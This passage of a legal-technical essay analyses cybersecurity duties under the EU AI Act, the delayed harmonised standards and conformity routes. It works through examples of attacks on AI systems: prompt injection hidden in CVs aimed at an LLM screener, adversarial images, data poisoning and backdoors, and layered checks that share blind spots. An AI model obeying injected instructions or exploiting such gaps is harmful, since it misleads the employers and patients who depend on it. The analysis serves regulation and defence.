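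But the premises don't fully support the conclusion. Taking something into account only means considering it, and a judge who takes a thief's age into account can still convict her. "Technically feasible" is also a different standard from "accepted". The new X-ray defence may well be feasible although few engineers have heard of it, so Article 9(5) could require more than accepted practice. The same paragraph also calls for mitigation and control of risks that "cannot be eliminated", so its drafters evidently expected some risks to remain despite good design and still required providers to address them.

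The argument from Article 9(3) is harder to answer, but the article covers risks that a provider can mitigate by giving information, and warning hospitals would reduce the risk from most attacks at least slightly. On the broad reading, the law would also give a danger less weight the harder it was to mitigate, which would be strange.

The argument for the result reading starts from different words:

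1. High-risk systems "shall comply" with the requirements, and Article 15(5) provides that they "shall be resilient" against attacks.
2. Article 8(1) also requires providers to take the risk management system into account when ensuring compliance.
3. Under Article 9(5), the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be one that is "judged to be acceptable". Residual risk is the risk that remains after all measures have been taken.
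4. For some systems, no available combination of measures will reduce the risk that far.
5. A provider therefore may not market those systems.

The testing rules in Article 9 fit this reading. Before marketing a system, a provider has to test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, and a threshold would have little purpose if a system that missed it could be sold anyway. In its standardisation request, the European Commission likewise asks for standards to ensure that high-risk systems "do not pose unacceptable risks" to important public interests. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) also concludes that nobody should deploy a system if even state-of-the-art measures can't bring its residual risk down to an acceptable level.

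The JRC's conclusion that compliance may not be feasible for some systems also makes sense only on the result reading. On the ceiling reading, providers would only have to follow what engineers accept as good practice, so a lack of defences could never make compliance impossible. But the JRC's conclusion concerns the 2021 draft, so it can't settle the meaning of the final text.

The result reading has weak points too. The unqualified word "resilient" gives it little support, since Article 15(1) requires only an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. More seriously, Article 9(5) doesn't specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable. For most Annex III systems, the provider makes the initial judgment, and the Act sets no numerical limit. A company that wants to sell its product will seldom judge the risk unacceptable. A market surveillance authority may later disagree, but it will have trouble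 proving its case without reliable figures on how often such attacks occur.

Officials do not seem to have chosen between the readings. The AI Office (2025), the part of the Commission that oversees the Act's implementation, wrote in slides for an April 2025 webinar that a high-risk system that is not cybersecure is "by definition" not safe. The same slide lists compliance with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity practice" among the requirements. Slides are not a legal interpretation, but the slide's author apparently saw no conflict between the two statements.

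The state-of-the-art provision and Article 9(5) may not conflict. The state of the art can determine which measures an authority may blame a provider for leaving out, while Article 9(5) determines whether the provider may sell the system with the risk that remains. This reading fits the text better than treating the state of the art as a ceiling on the provider's duties, because it gives both provisions an effect. The X-ray company would not have to install an experimental defence, but it could not justify selling an unacceptably risky product by pointing out that no accepted defence exists.

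The choice of reading matters when the same model is used in different ways. In one hospital, the software marks suspicious spots for a radiologist who examines every image. In another, patients are sent home based on its output, without a doctor looking at the image. The model, the attack and the accepted defences are the same, so under the ceiling reading the company has little reason to treat the two products differently. Under the result reading, it could probably sell the first but perhaps not the second. This example doesn't settle how far measures such as a radiologist's review can make up for a model's weaknesses.

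### How much risk is acceptable

Critics of the result reading can object that it would keep useful products off the market. If the software finds fractures that tired doctors miss, banning it because of a rare attack might harm more patients than it protects.

That objection is not decisive, because "acceptable" does not mean zero risk. Teichmann connects Article 9(5) with ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a principle from safety regulation that requires a manufacturer to keep reducing a risk until further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Kalkar judgment accepted a residual risk even for a nuclear reactor. The authority could grant a licence without ruling out an accident with absolute certainty, but the probability had to be lower the more serious the possible harm was.

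A rough calculation illustrates such a judgement. Suppose the software reads 200,000 X-rays a year, attackers manipulate one in 100,000, and every attack succeeds. If the software also misreads 1% of ordinary images, the attacks add two errors a year to about 2,000, and the company could reasonably call the extra risk acceptable. Now suppose an automatic border gate checks 200,000 faces a year, and one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor using an attack that always works. The gate then admits 200 impostors a year, which a border authority would be unlikely to accept.

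The share of attacks is the least certain part of the calculation, because there are hardly any reliable records of such attacks. The two readings also differ in who bears this uncertainty. On the ceiling reading, patients and other members of the public bear it, since the company may sell as soon as it has followed accepted practice. On the result reading, the company bears it, because it has to justify a judgement that it can't fully support with evidence. The Act leans towards putting the uncertainty on the company, because Article 11 requires the provider's technical documentation to demonstrate compliance.

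### Standards that wait for practice

On either reading, accepted practice matters a great deal, but the way it is established is circular. The European Commission has requested harmonised standards that reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art, yet engineers often look to standards to find out what the state of the art is. The BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, advises operators of critical infrastructure that they can determine it from existing national or international standards, or from examples proven in practice. Teichmann similarly describes harmonised standards as a way to turn state-of-the-art techniques into accepted practice.

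In most fields this does no harm, because practice comes first. Competent firms stored passwords in scrambled form long before auditors expected it, so security standards could describe what those firms already did. An AI security standard can't do the same for undetectable backdoors or prompt injection, because no firm has a method that reliably stops them.

Under the Commission's request, the standards must, where applicable, include "objectively verifiable criteria and implementable methods" for assessing compliance, and they must offer at least a range of technical solutions from which manufacturers can choose. The drafters are supposed to take these from established practice, but for some attacks no established practice exists. They may have to prescribe a procedure for choosing and testing defences instead of a result that the defences must achieve.

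The ceiling reading would make this problem worse. If a provider owes nothing where no practice exists, it has little commercial reason to develop one. The first company to adopt the new X-ray defence would pay for the tests and possibly lose some accuracy, while its competitors could legally wait. Under the result reading, providers have a reason to move first, because a company that can't sell its product until the risk is acceptable may well pay independent researchers to attack a promising defence. If the defence survives, others can adopt it.

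Accepted practice could also emerge without a standard. The Commission's definition refers to "consolidated findings of science", and researchers agree more about how defences fail than about which ones work. Few specialists would now trust a defence that its developers had tested only with attacks designed for other defences. A court could treat this view as part of the state of the art and find that a provider which relied on such a test fell short, even though no harmonised standard required a better one. The provider would reply that the definition also requires acceptance as good practice, and that agreement among researchers does not establish industry practice. The checks that Buscemi and colleagues derived from the Act would give this reply some support, because they call for red teaming but do not require attacks adapted to the defence.

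## How providers can show conformity without a settled benchmark

A harmonised standard for cybersecurity would settle many of these disputes in practice. A provider that followed it could compare its test results with the standard's criteria, and an authority that still objected would have to explain why. The Commission asked for such a standard in 2023, but it is still a draft. For now, a provider has to show conformity using that draft, its own tests and the routes available under other EU laws.

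### Missed deadlines and a faster procedure

The Commission's request of May 2023 gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to deliver the standards. Two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the officials had found problems with the level of technical detail, what each standard covered and how the standards fitted together. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In June the Commission updated its request and moved the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament.

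In October 2025, the two organisations changed their procedure. Normally, national standards bodies comment and vote on a draft in a public enquiry, the committee revises the text, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the result. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two exceptional measures. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the enquiry could skip the formal vote, with the committee dealing with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

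This saves months, but mistakes that reviewers have already found may stay in the first version. For example, the published standard could keep the cybersecurity draft's narrow definition of adversarial examples even if an engineer objected to it during the enquiry. Providers would then get a presumption of conformity from the uncorrected version.

The first standard to come out covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July 2026. The standard took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 sets requirements for a provider's procedures, such as who is responsible for what. It doesn't help much with Article 15, because a provider can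 document its tests properly even if its model fails them.

The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, went out for enquiry in May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in its catalogue entry. In Germany, the enquiry closed on 15 July. The catalogue entry gave 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. In late October, the European Parliament's researchers still listed every requested standard except EN 18286 as under development.

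After the standard is published, the Commission has to assess the text before it publishes a reference. For EN 18286, about eleven weeks passed between the announcement and the reference. At the same pace, a cybersecurity standard published on 12 January would take legal effect around the end of March, eight months before the requirements start to apply to Annex III systems. It would probably take longer, because this standard contains far more disputed technical matter. The standardisation request expires on 28 February 2027, so if publication slipped by seven weeks, the Commission would probably have to extend the request or issue a new one.

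The Commission could also adopt "common specifications" under Article 41. These give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. In February 2026, it said that it was not planning any but would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate. In the meantime, it was considering guidance, which would help providers understand what the Commission expects but would not give them a presumption of conformity.

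### What the draft standard contains

The draft by CEN and CENELEC arranges a provider's work in a sequence that runs from the system's surroundings to its paperwork. For a company that builds CV-sorting software on a language model, the sequence might look like this:

1. **Circumstances.** The company describes how employers use the software and which parts need protection. Applicants can upload any text they like, for example, and recruiters read only the 20 highest-ranked CVs.
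2. **Vulnerabilities.** It identifies weaknesses that come from the model, such as the lack of a firm boundary between the employer's instructions and an applicant's text.
3. **Threats.** It works out who might exploit them. One applicant may hide a sentence in her CV, and a website may sell the same trick to thousands.
4. **Risks.** It estimates how likely each attack is and how much harm it would do, decides which risks it can accept, and passes the results to its general risk management.
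5. **Measures.** For each attack on Article 15's list, it considers ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. The draft has a separate clause for threats to generative AI.
6. **Testing.** It tests the software against poisoning, manipulated inputs and leaks, has a red team combine several attacks, and repeats tests when certain events in the software's life call for it.
7. **Documentation.** It records each step and writes instructions for the employers who use the software.

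The testing clause has a heading for assumptions about what the attacker knows. These assumptions can change a result a great deal. Mądry and colleagues found that their model did much better against attackers who didn't know its parameters. If a provider could choose the weaker attacker without giving a reason, it could raise its score without improving its model.

The draft's definition of a cybersecurity risk may not cover harm to job applicants. It refers to "loss or disruption" caused by an incident, and a note adds that such a risk can harm "an organization". But an employer tricked by a hidden sentence may still hire somebody competent and lose nothing, even though an honest applicant loses her interview. The Commission has already decided that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, could not serve as the basis for the Act's quality management duty, because its concept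 of risk and its overall aim differed too much from the Act's. That objection applies less to the cybersecurity draft, which also contains the Act's own definition of risk and mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights in its introduction. A provider that uses the draft should still count harm to applicants separately from harm to its customers.

### Objective criteria and justified exceptions

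The draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal, according to its scope clause. The draft's introduction contains four principles for interpreting the text. Under Principle 3, a provider may use alternative measures where specific techniques are "not reasonably attainable", if it can justify those measures in its technical documentation.

These two provisions can be compatible if the criteria concern results. If a criterion limited how often a skilled tester may get an unsuitable CV onto the shortlist, the company could use any technique, including one that no standard mentions, such as re-ranking each CV with one sentence removed at a time and flagging those whose rank suddenly drops. The tester's success rate would show whether the technique worked. If the criteria instead described particular techniques, a company that used a different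 one would have no objective measure for it, and its own justification would be the main evidence. The draft's clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for separate pass marks for every attack and type of product.

Whether a technique is "reasonably attainable" under Principle 3 seems to depend on the type of AI system and its context, not on the individual company's budget. The text explains the exception by techniques that are not equally mature or available for all "AI system types and contexts". If budget counted, a start-up could leave out an expensive red-team test that a large competitor has to run on the same kind of software. The checklist that the Commission uses to review standards supports this reading, because it calls for requirements on the product's design and properties, not on the company's competence or resources. It also calls for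 reproducible tests and for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and "reasonably attainable" may not meet those criteria.

Lawyers could also dispute whether a provider that relies on Principle 3 keeps the presumption of conformity. The provider would say that it followed the standard, including its exceptions. An authority could answer that the presumption extends only to requirements the standard covers, and that a standard which leaves the solution to the provider covers very little. The authority's argument seems stronger, at least where there is no criterion for measuring the result. A careful provider would therefore document an alternative measure as thoroughly as if it had no standard to rely on.

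Official benchmarks are unlikely to cover cybersecurity soon, because Article 15(2), which requires the Commission to encourage their development, doesn't mention cybersecurity. Even if a robustness benchmark included some attacks, a good score would only be evidence, because the Act attaches no presumption of conformity to benchmarks.

### The burden of proof

According to a recital in the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, a provider that follows parts of a harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the requirements those parts cover. After the Commission publishes a reference to the standard, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object that the standard falls short. The Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference, which limits or ends the presumption of conformity.

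Annex IV of the Act sets out what the technical documentation must contain, which normally includes a list of the harmonised standards the provider applied. A provider that applied none must instead describe in detail how it met the requirements, and list any other standards and specifications it used. The documentation must also cover the cybersecurity measures and include dated, signed test reports.

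A provider can cite prEN 18282 among these other specifications. The draft carries a warning that it may change without notice and that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard, so following it proves little on its own. But a company that has worked through it can show that it looked for the same weaknesses as the committee's experts. It should record which version it used. The German standards body sells the text from €149.80, so price is hardly an obstacle.

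The provider's own tests will be the core of the file. Suppose the company with the CV-sorting software decides in advance that at most 2% of manipulated CVs may get onto the shortlist. It hires outside testers, tells them how its defence works and asks them for 500 manipulated CVs.

| Successful attacks out of 500 | Measured rate | Upper limit with 95% confidence | Meets the 2% criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
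| 0 | 0.0% | 0.6% | Yes |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.8% | Yes |
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.1% | No |
| 10 | 2.0% | 3.4% | No |

If ten attacks succeed, the measured rate equals the limit, but the true rate could easily be higher. The company can be confident of meeting its criterion only if four or fewer succeed.

The statistics are valid only if the 500 CVs resemble the attacks the software will face later, which nobody can guarantee. Applicants may discover a kind of sentence that none of the testers thought of, and it may work every time. The report should therefore include the types of attack tested, what the testers knew, how long they had, and what would prompt a new test.

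The company also needs to justify the 2% limit, since the Act doesn't supply one. It could do so by estimating the consequences. If a vacancy attracts 300 applicants and one in 100 hides an instruction, the software receives three manipulated CVs. If 2% of such attempts succeed, a manipulated CV would reach the shortlist in about one in 17 vacancies. The company might call this acceptable because a recruiter reads every shortlisted CV. An inspector could dispute the figure of one in 100 or ask what happens to the honest applicant who came 21st. Debating these stated assumptions would be more useful than debating whether the software is "secure".

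### Who checks the argument

Under Article 43, providers of most Annex III systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, as Compliance Kit's *Conformity Assessment (Article 43 EU AI Act)* summarises. A missing standard changes the procedure for biometric systems and some products.

| System | Provider fully applies the relevant harmonised standards | Standards are missing or only partly applied |
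|---|---|---|
| Most Annex III systems, such as CV sorting and credit scoring | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | Provider chooses self-assessment or a notified body | Notified body |
| Products under Annex I, such as X-ray software | Procedure in the product's own law | Same procedure, but without any option to skip outside assessment by applying standards |

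Every provider of an Annex III biometric system will need an assessment by a notified body until the Commission references standards for the requirements on the system itself or adopts common specifications. EN 18286 doesn't remove this obligation because it covers the company's quality management.

Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it applies harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the manufacturer of a high-risk AI product may use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

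A notified body can examine the technical documentation, ask for more evidence and run its own tests. If nothing else is sufficient, it can also get access to the trained model and its parameters. This is much more scrutiny than a self-assessment, and it should catch a provider that tested its defence only against weak attacks. But the notified body has no agreed test either. One might accept a robust accuracy of 70% and another might not, and the provider can generally choose which one to hire. (For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.)

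The Act's conformity assessment rule makes sense for biometrics, where an outside examiner must assess the system if no standard exists. It is harder to defend for CV-sorting software built on a language model. Engineers have no reliable defence against prompt injection, yet nobody outside the company has to review its argument for compliance before the software goes on sale. A market surveillance authority may ask for the company's documentation later, perhaps after newspapers report that applicants have been cheating. By then the company can't fix gaps in its original tests, and a report written after the incident is unlikely to convince the authority.

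### Certificates under the Cybersecurity Act

A provider can also use the presumption of conformity that Article 42(2) attaches to a certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The presumption covers only what the certificate covers, so it currently offers little for AI-specific attacks. The first European certification scheme, EUCC, is for hardware and software products such as chips and smart cards. An evaluator checks the product against a list of security claims. Suppose a hospital supplier obtained a certificate stating that only authorised staff can open its X-ray archive. The certificate would be good evidence that the archive is protected from intruders who want to alter stored images, but it would not cover an image that somebody had manipulated before it reached the archive.

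In principle, a manufacturer could add a claim that its model resists adversarial examples. The evaluator would then have to choose the attacks, the size of the permitted changes to the input and a pass mark, and engineers have not agreed on these choices. A scheme designed for AI could settle them, but drafting it would involve the same difficulties as drafting prEN 18282.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

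Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act offers a route for high-risk AI systems that are also products with digital elements. Such a product counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it satisfies three conditions:

1. The product itself meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, for example on access control and secure default settings.
2. The manufacturer handles vulnerabilities as that law requires, for instance by supplying security updates.
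3. The manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

Suppose an employer installs the CV-sorting software on its own servers. The software encrypts its data, accepts only genuine updates and has no known bugs in its code, but a hidden sentence in a CV still puts an applicant at the top. If only the first two conditions applied, ordinary software security might be enough for this product to comply with Article 15. The third condition prevents that, because the declaration must demonstrate the protection Article 15 requires, which includes protection against inputs designed to make a model err. Recital 77 of the AI Act supports this reading. It states that the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should consider AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

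The safeguard is weaker in practice than it looks, because the manufacturer writes the declaration, and for many products no outside body checks it before the sale. A careless manufacturer could falsely claim the protection required by Article 15 and keep no evidence of it, and an authority would find out only if it asked for the technical documentation. An honest manufacturer still needs the same tests for AI-specific attacks, so this route mainly saves it from duplicating paperwork on ordinary software security.

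Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act will not supply the missing benchmark soon. CEN and CENELEC published the first on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others are in preparation. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the published standard sets out generic principles for managing cybersecurity from design to the end of support, for products as different as door locks and web browsers. Such general principles are unlikely to specify how many manipulated CVs a provider's software may rank too highly.

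The Cyber Resilience Act may be stricter than the AI Act on one point. Its essential requirements include selling products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Every provider of software built on a language model knows about prompt injection, and many could demonstrate it on their own product. Read literally, the requirement would keep most such software off the market. It is qualified by the words "where applicable" and tied to the manufacturer's risk assessment, and its drafters evidently had repairable bugs in mind. Still, a manufacturer that takes this route has to explain why a known weakness it cannot repair is compatible with the requirement.

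The route is also unavailable for many high-risk systems. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to medical devices, so the maker of the X-ray software can't use this route. That Act covers cloud services only where they support a function of a product, such as the storage behind a connected camera, so it probably wouldn't cover CV-sorting software that employers use entirely through a website.

### Criticism of the standards process

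If the standards will define "appropriate" cybersecurity, it matters who writes them. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about how the AI standards were being written. It argued that large technology companies dominated the committee, and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of participating consultants, and the committee's minutes and working documents.

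The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016, the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In 2024, it found an overriding public interest in making them available to the public. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the drafting should be open as well.

The Commission disagreed, arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the judgments don't cover drafts or minutes. It added that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. It also said that its digital department did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. But it mentioned in the same reply that five AI Office officials have access to the committee's folders. Although that access may not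 legally count as holding the documents, it makes not receiving them directly a weaker reason for refusing to release them.

The Commission responded to the claim of industry dominance by citing a March 2025 questionnaire indicating that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It acknowledged that it had no official statistics, and the "independents" could include the consultants whose clients the complainant wanted to know. The Commission also defended a strong role for industry because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the standards' main users. That is a fair point for cybersecurity, since few people outside companies and universities have ever attacked a model. But a provider has an interest in an acceptance criterion that its own product already meets.

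In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the court had never decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and the standards undergo a meaningful review before the Commission approves them. Anjinho still suggested ways to open up the process, which *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) publicised two days later.

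The decision leaves outsiders with limited ways to check the cybersecurity standard. Anyone could comment on the draft during the enquiry, and the finished text will be accessible once it has legal effect. But if its acceptance criteria are lenient, the public may be unable to find out who argued for them or what evidence the committee saw.

Casarosa's concern in *The risk of unreliable standards* is that ENISA, the EU agency with the most relevant expertise, has only an advisory role. It sits in a forum with CEN and CENELEC, which can therefore advise the Commission on a standardisation request that the Commission then addresses to them. The European Parliament had wanted a stronger role for ENISA, but the final Act did not include one. Casarosa also criticises the lack of a timetable for updating the standards. The October 2025 decision partly addresses this, since the committee is supposed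 to start on the next version immediately after publication. However, the committee is doing so to catch up on comments, and new attacks will keep appearing after that.

When the EU postponed the high-risk rules, it explained in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) that late standards had made compliance harder than expected. This has not satisfied critics of the Act's burden on companies. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU has only gained time. Extra time does help with the cybersecurity standard, because part of the delay came from drafting problems that a committee can fix. It will not give the committee a solution to prompt injection, though, and a provider that waits for the final text may still have to justify its own defence.

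## Whether a system can comply when its model cannot be secured

A provider with a model that nobody can reliably defend may still argue that the product around it is secure enough. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) laid the ground for this argument with its 2023 principles. The argument has four steps:

1. The cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system, and the model is only one component of it.
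2. The Act allows some risk to remain after the provider has taken its measures.
3. Measures around the model, such as access control or human review, can bring the risk down to an acceptable level even if attacks on the model itself would succeed.
4. A system with a vulnerable model can therefore comply.

The JRC's exception for some systems that use emerging AI technologies makes sense only if step 3 fails for them.

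### The system and its components

The wording of Article 15 mostly supports step 1, since it requires "high-risk AI systems" to be resilient. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) similarly treat several AI systems, including AI agents that work together, as one system if they jointly influence a decision about a person. This rule concerns classification and is meant to stop providers from splitting a high-risk product into harmless-looking modules. Still, it would be odd to consider the whole product when deciding whether the requirements apply, but only the model when deciding whether the product meets them.

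But the last sentence of Article 15(5) refers to inputs designed to make "the AI model" err. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* reads the paragraph as requiring the provider to assess each component individually and then combine the results. On this reading, even if hospitals lock their doors, the maker of X-ray software has to test the model by attacking it, record how often it fails and explain which other component makes up for the failures.

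This objection doesn't refute the JRC's conclusion. If the model fails on every manipulated image but another component keeps manipulated images out, the combined result can still be good. The objection does change the evidence the provider needs. That change seems worthwhile, because a provider that has never attacked its model doesn't know how much the system depends on the other component.

How to combine the results depends on how the components are connected. Suppose identity-checking software contains a face matcher and a document reader, and an attacker can fool each in 10% of attempts, independently of the other. If she has to fool both, she succeeds in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attempts. If fooling either one is enough, she succeeds in 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. The component scores are the same in both designs, so a file that lists them without describing the design is of little use.

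It is also unclear how an authority would view attacks that one component lets through and another stops. Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, ask whether repeated near misses could count as proof of deficient risk management. If a filter in CV-sorting software catches 400 manipulated rankings a month, the provider will present the log as proof that the system works, while an inspector may conclude that the provider is selling a model it knows to be weak. On the JRC's argument the provider is right, but the log records only the attacks the filter caught, so the provider still needs to test how many it missed.

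### What measures around the model can do

Step 2 is fairly well supported, because Article 9(5) allows for residual risk. But that risk has to be acceptable for each hazard, and a measure counts only against the attacks it makes rarer or less harmful, so strong passwords can't compensate for vulnerability to prompt injection.

A simple formula shows where such measures can help:

expected harmful decisions = N × a × m × c

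Here N is the number of inputs, a is the share that an attacker has manipulated, m is the chance that the model errs on a manipulated input, and c is the chance that no later check catches the error. If nobody can secure the model, m may be close to 1, so the provider has to make a or c very small.

Access control helps prevent attacks only if the attacker has no legitimate reason to submit input. Systems that process job or loan applications are meant to accept input from strangers, so requiring a login doesn't keep attackers out. The provider then has to rely on screening the input, often with another model that the attacker can also learn to fool, and on catching errors afterwards.

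For applications built on language models, Momcilovic and colleagues describe five layers where a developer can add protection:

- the interface, for example with access controls or a limit on the length of the text
- checks on the text before the model receives it
- the model's own training
- checks on the output, by software or by a person
- help for whoever uses the output, such as tools for verifying it

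They add a sixth layer to monitor and update the other five. They expect some attacks to succeed anyway and judge an application largely by how well it copes with those.

Adding layers may help less than a provider expects, because the layers can miss the same attacks. Three checks that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss only 0.8% if their failures were independent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but would still miss 20% if they all failed on the same inputs. An attacker who knows about the checks will look for inputs that get past all of them, and checks that use similar language models probably miss some of the same attacks.

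Relying on human review to meet the cybersecurity requirement also raises a legal difficulty. Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, and the European Commission's draft guidelines describe human oversight as a prerequisite for complying with the high-risk rules at all. Because a provider must make oversight possible anyway, an inspector may not accept the same reviewer as a cybersecurity measure. Telling the reviewer in the manual to be careful is not a technical solution, so the provider has a better case if it built something that lets her notice a mistake, such as a screen that shows the X-ray next to the software's finding.

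### A diagnostic tool in a hospital

The JRC's example is a favourable case, in which trained staff operate a diagnostic tool that runs locally. If the X-ray software runs on the hospital's own computers, images go from the scanner to a workstation over an internal network, so an outsider who wants to hide a fracture has to break into the network or bribe an employee. Evasion is then largely an ordinary security problem with ordinary solutions. For example, the scanner can digitally sign each image, and the software can reject any image altered since.

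Data poisoning and model poisoning happen before the software reaches the hospital, so the closed network doesn't prevent them. It makes a backdoor harder to use, because somebody has to get the trigger into an image. But some triggers can occur without an attacker's help, such as a particular style of metal marker used to show whether an X-ray is of the left or right arm. A provider might discover such a trigger by comparing error rates between hospitals.

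Running the software locally helps confidentiality by preventing outsiders from querying the model, which makes membership inference difficult. But it also gives every hospital a copy of the model, and a thief who steals one copy can use it to prepare attacks on all the others.

Adversarial training would probably do more harm than good here, because it lowers accuracy on unmanipulated images. The best protection is the radiologist, because she looks at the X-ray itself. A pattern too faint for her to see may fool the model, but it leaves the fracture as visible to her as before. Suppose attackers manipulate one image in 100,000, the model errs on all of these, and she catches 90% of the errors. Then one image in a million leads to a wrong diagnosis because of an attack. The provider should measure the share of errors radiologists catch when the software's wrong finding is on the screen,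 since a radiologist who has learned to trust the software may look less carefully than one who works alone.

Momcilovic and colleagues propose setting out arguments like this as an assurance case, a tree of claims, each with its evidence and the known ways it could fail. One claim in the hospital's case might be that no outsider can alter an image, with the signature test as evidence. The claim fails if a patient brings a disc of X-rays from another clinic, which the hospital's scanner never signed. The provider can have the software label such images and leave them entirely to the radiologist. When researchers publish a new attack, the provider can look up which claims it undermines instead of starting again.

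The JRC's argument works well for this product, but only while the hospital uses it as described. If the hospital starts sending patients home without a radiologist's review, c rises from 0.1 to 1, and ten times as many attacks lead to a wrong diagnosis.

### A credit scorer that uses verified records

A loan applicant supplies part of the input, but the bank can verify most of it. It can check her missed payments with a credit agency and her income against tax or payroll records. Suppose only three of her answers remain unverified: the purpose of the loan (12 options), her occupational group (20 options) and how long she has lived at her address (10 options). There are 12 × 20 × 10 = 2,400 combinations, and a computer can quickly score all of them. If the bank would refuse her under every combination, she cannot get the loan by answering these questions falsely.

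This amounts to a mathematical certificate, and unlike the certificates for images, it covers the manipulation that a real attacker would attempt. If the result does depend on an unverified answer, the software can pass the application to a loan officer and show which answer needs to be verified.

Trying every combination also reveals any backdoor that these three answers could trigger, however cleverly a contractor hid it. The proof that some backdoors are undetectable doesn't apply here, because it concerns inputs with too many possible values for a tester to try them all. A contractor could also use the last digits of the requested amount as a secret signal, but the bank can round the amount to the nearest €100 before passing it to the model. Between €1,000 and €50,000, this leaves 491 amounts and about 1.2 million combinations for each applicant. A small model can still score them all,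 and the bank can look for suspicious results, such as a refusal at €9,900 and an approval at €10,000.

Verification shifts part of the risk to the records. Someone who uses a stolen identity or breaks into the credit agency's database gets a correct score based on false facts. Poisoning is also possible if the bank retrains the model on its own loans. A group of fraudsters could repay many small loans until the model rates their profile as safe, and then default on large ones. But this takes time and money, and the bank can limit how much any group of similar new accounts influences the training. It can also slow model extraction by limiting the number of applications from each verified person.

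Unlike the other providers in these examples, the bank also usually finds out when an attack has succeeded, because a fraudulent borrower tends to stop paying. It can then measure its losses and compare them with its estimates.

The argument for compliance is therefore strong here, mainly because the applicant can change so little. It would be much weaker if the lender's model used free text or data from the applicant's phone. The applicant would then control thousands of values, and the lender could neither verify them nor test every combination.

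### A language model that screens job applications

Anyone can send in a CV, and the employer can verify very little of it before choosing whom to interview. The most important attack is prompt injection, using instructions hidden in the CV. Training can make the model more resistant to these instructions, but not immune. Data poisoning also matters if the software learns from recruiters' decisions, and a manipulated CV might get the model to reveal the employer's confidential selection criteria.

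Suppose each manipulated CV has a 2% chance of reaching the shortlist. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

For 50 attempts, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. The table compares this model with a better-defended one, against which 0.5% of attempts succeed.

| Number of attempts | At least one success, 2% rate | At least one success, 0.5% rate |
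|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 50 | 64% | 22% |
| 200 | 98% | 63% |

The better model fails about as often after 200 attempts as the weaker one does after 50. Its advantage therefore largely disappears if an attacker makes four times as many attempts, and adding a sentence to a CV takes an applicant almost no effort.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Suppose 2% of manipulative texts work every time and the rest never work. If 50 applicants each write their own, the chance of at least one success is still 64%. But if somebody finds a text that works and sells it to all 50, they all succeed. Finding it takes 50 tries on average, which the seller can spread over many employers that use the same software. A shared text could then take all 20 places on a shortlist, compared with an average of one place for independent attempts.

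System-level measures give only partial protection. The software can convert each CV to an image and extract only the visible text, which removes hidden instructions but not visible ones. It can also use a second language model to check for instructions, but text that manipulates the first model may also manipulate the second.

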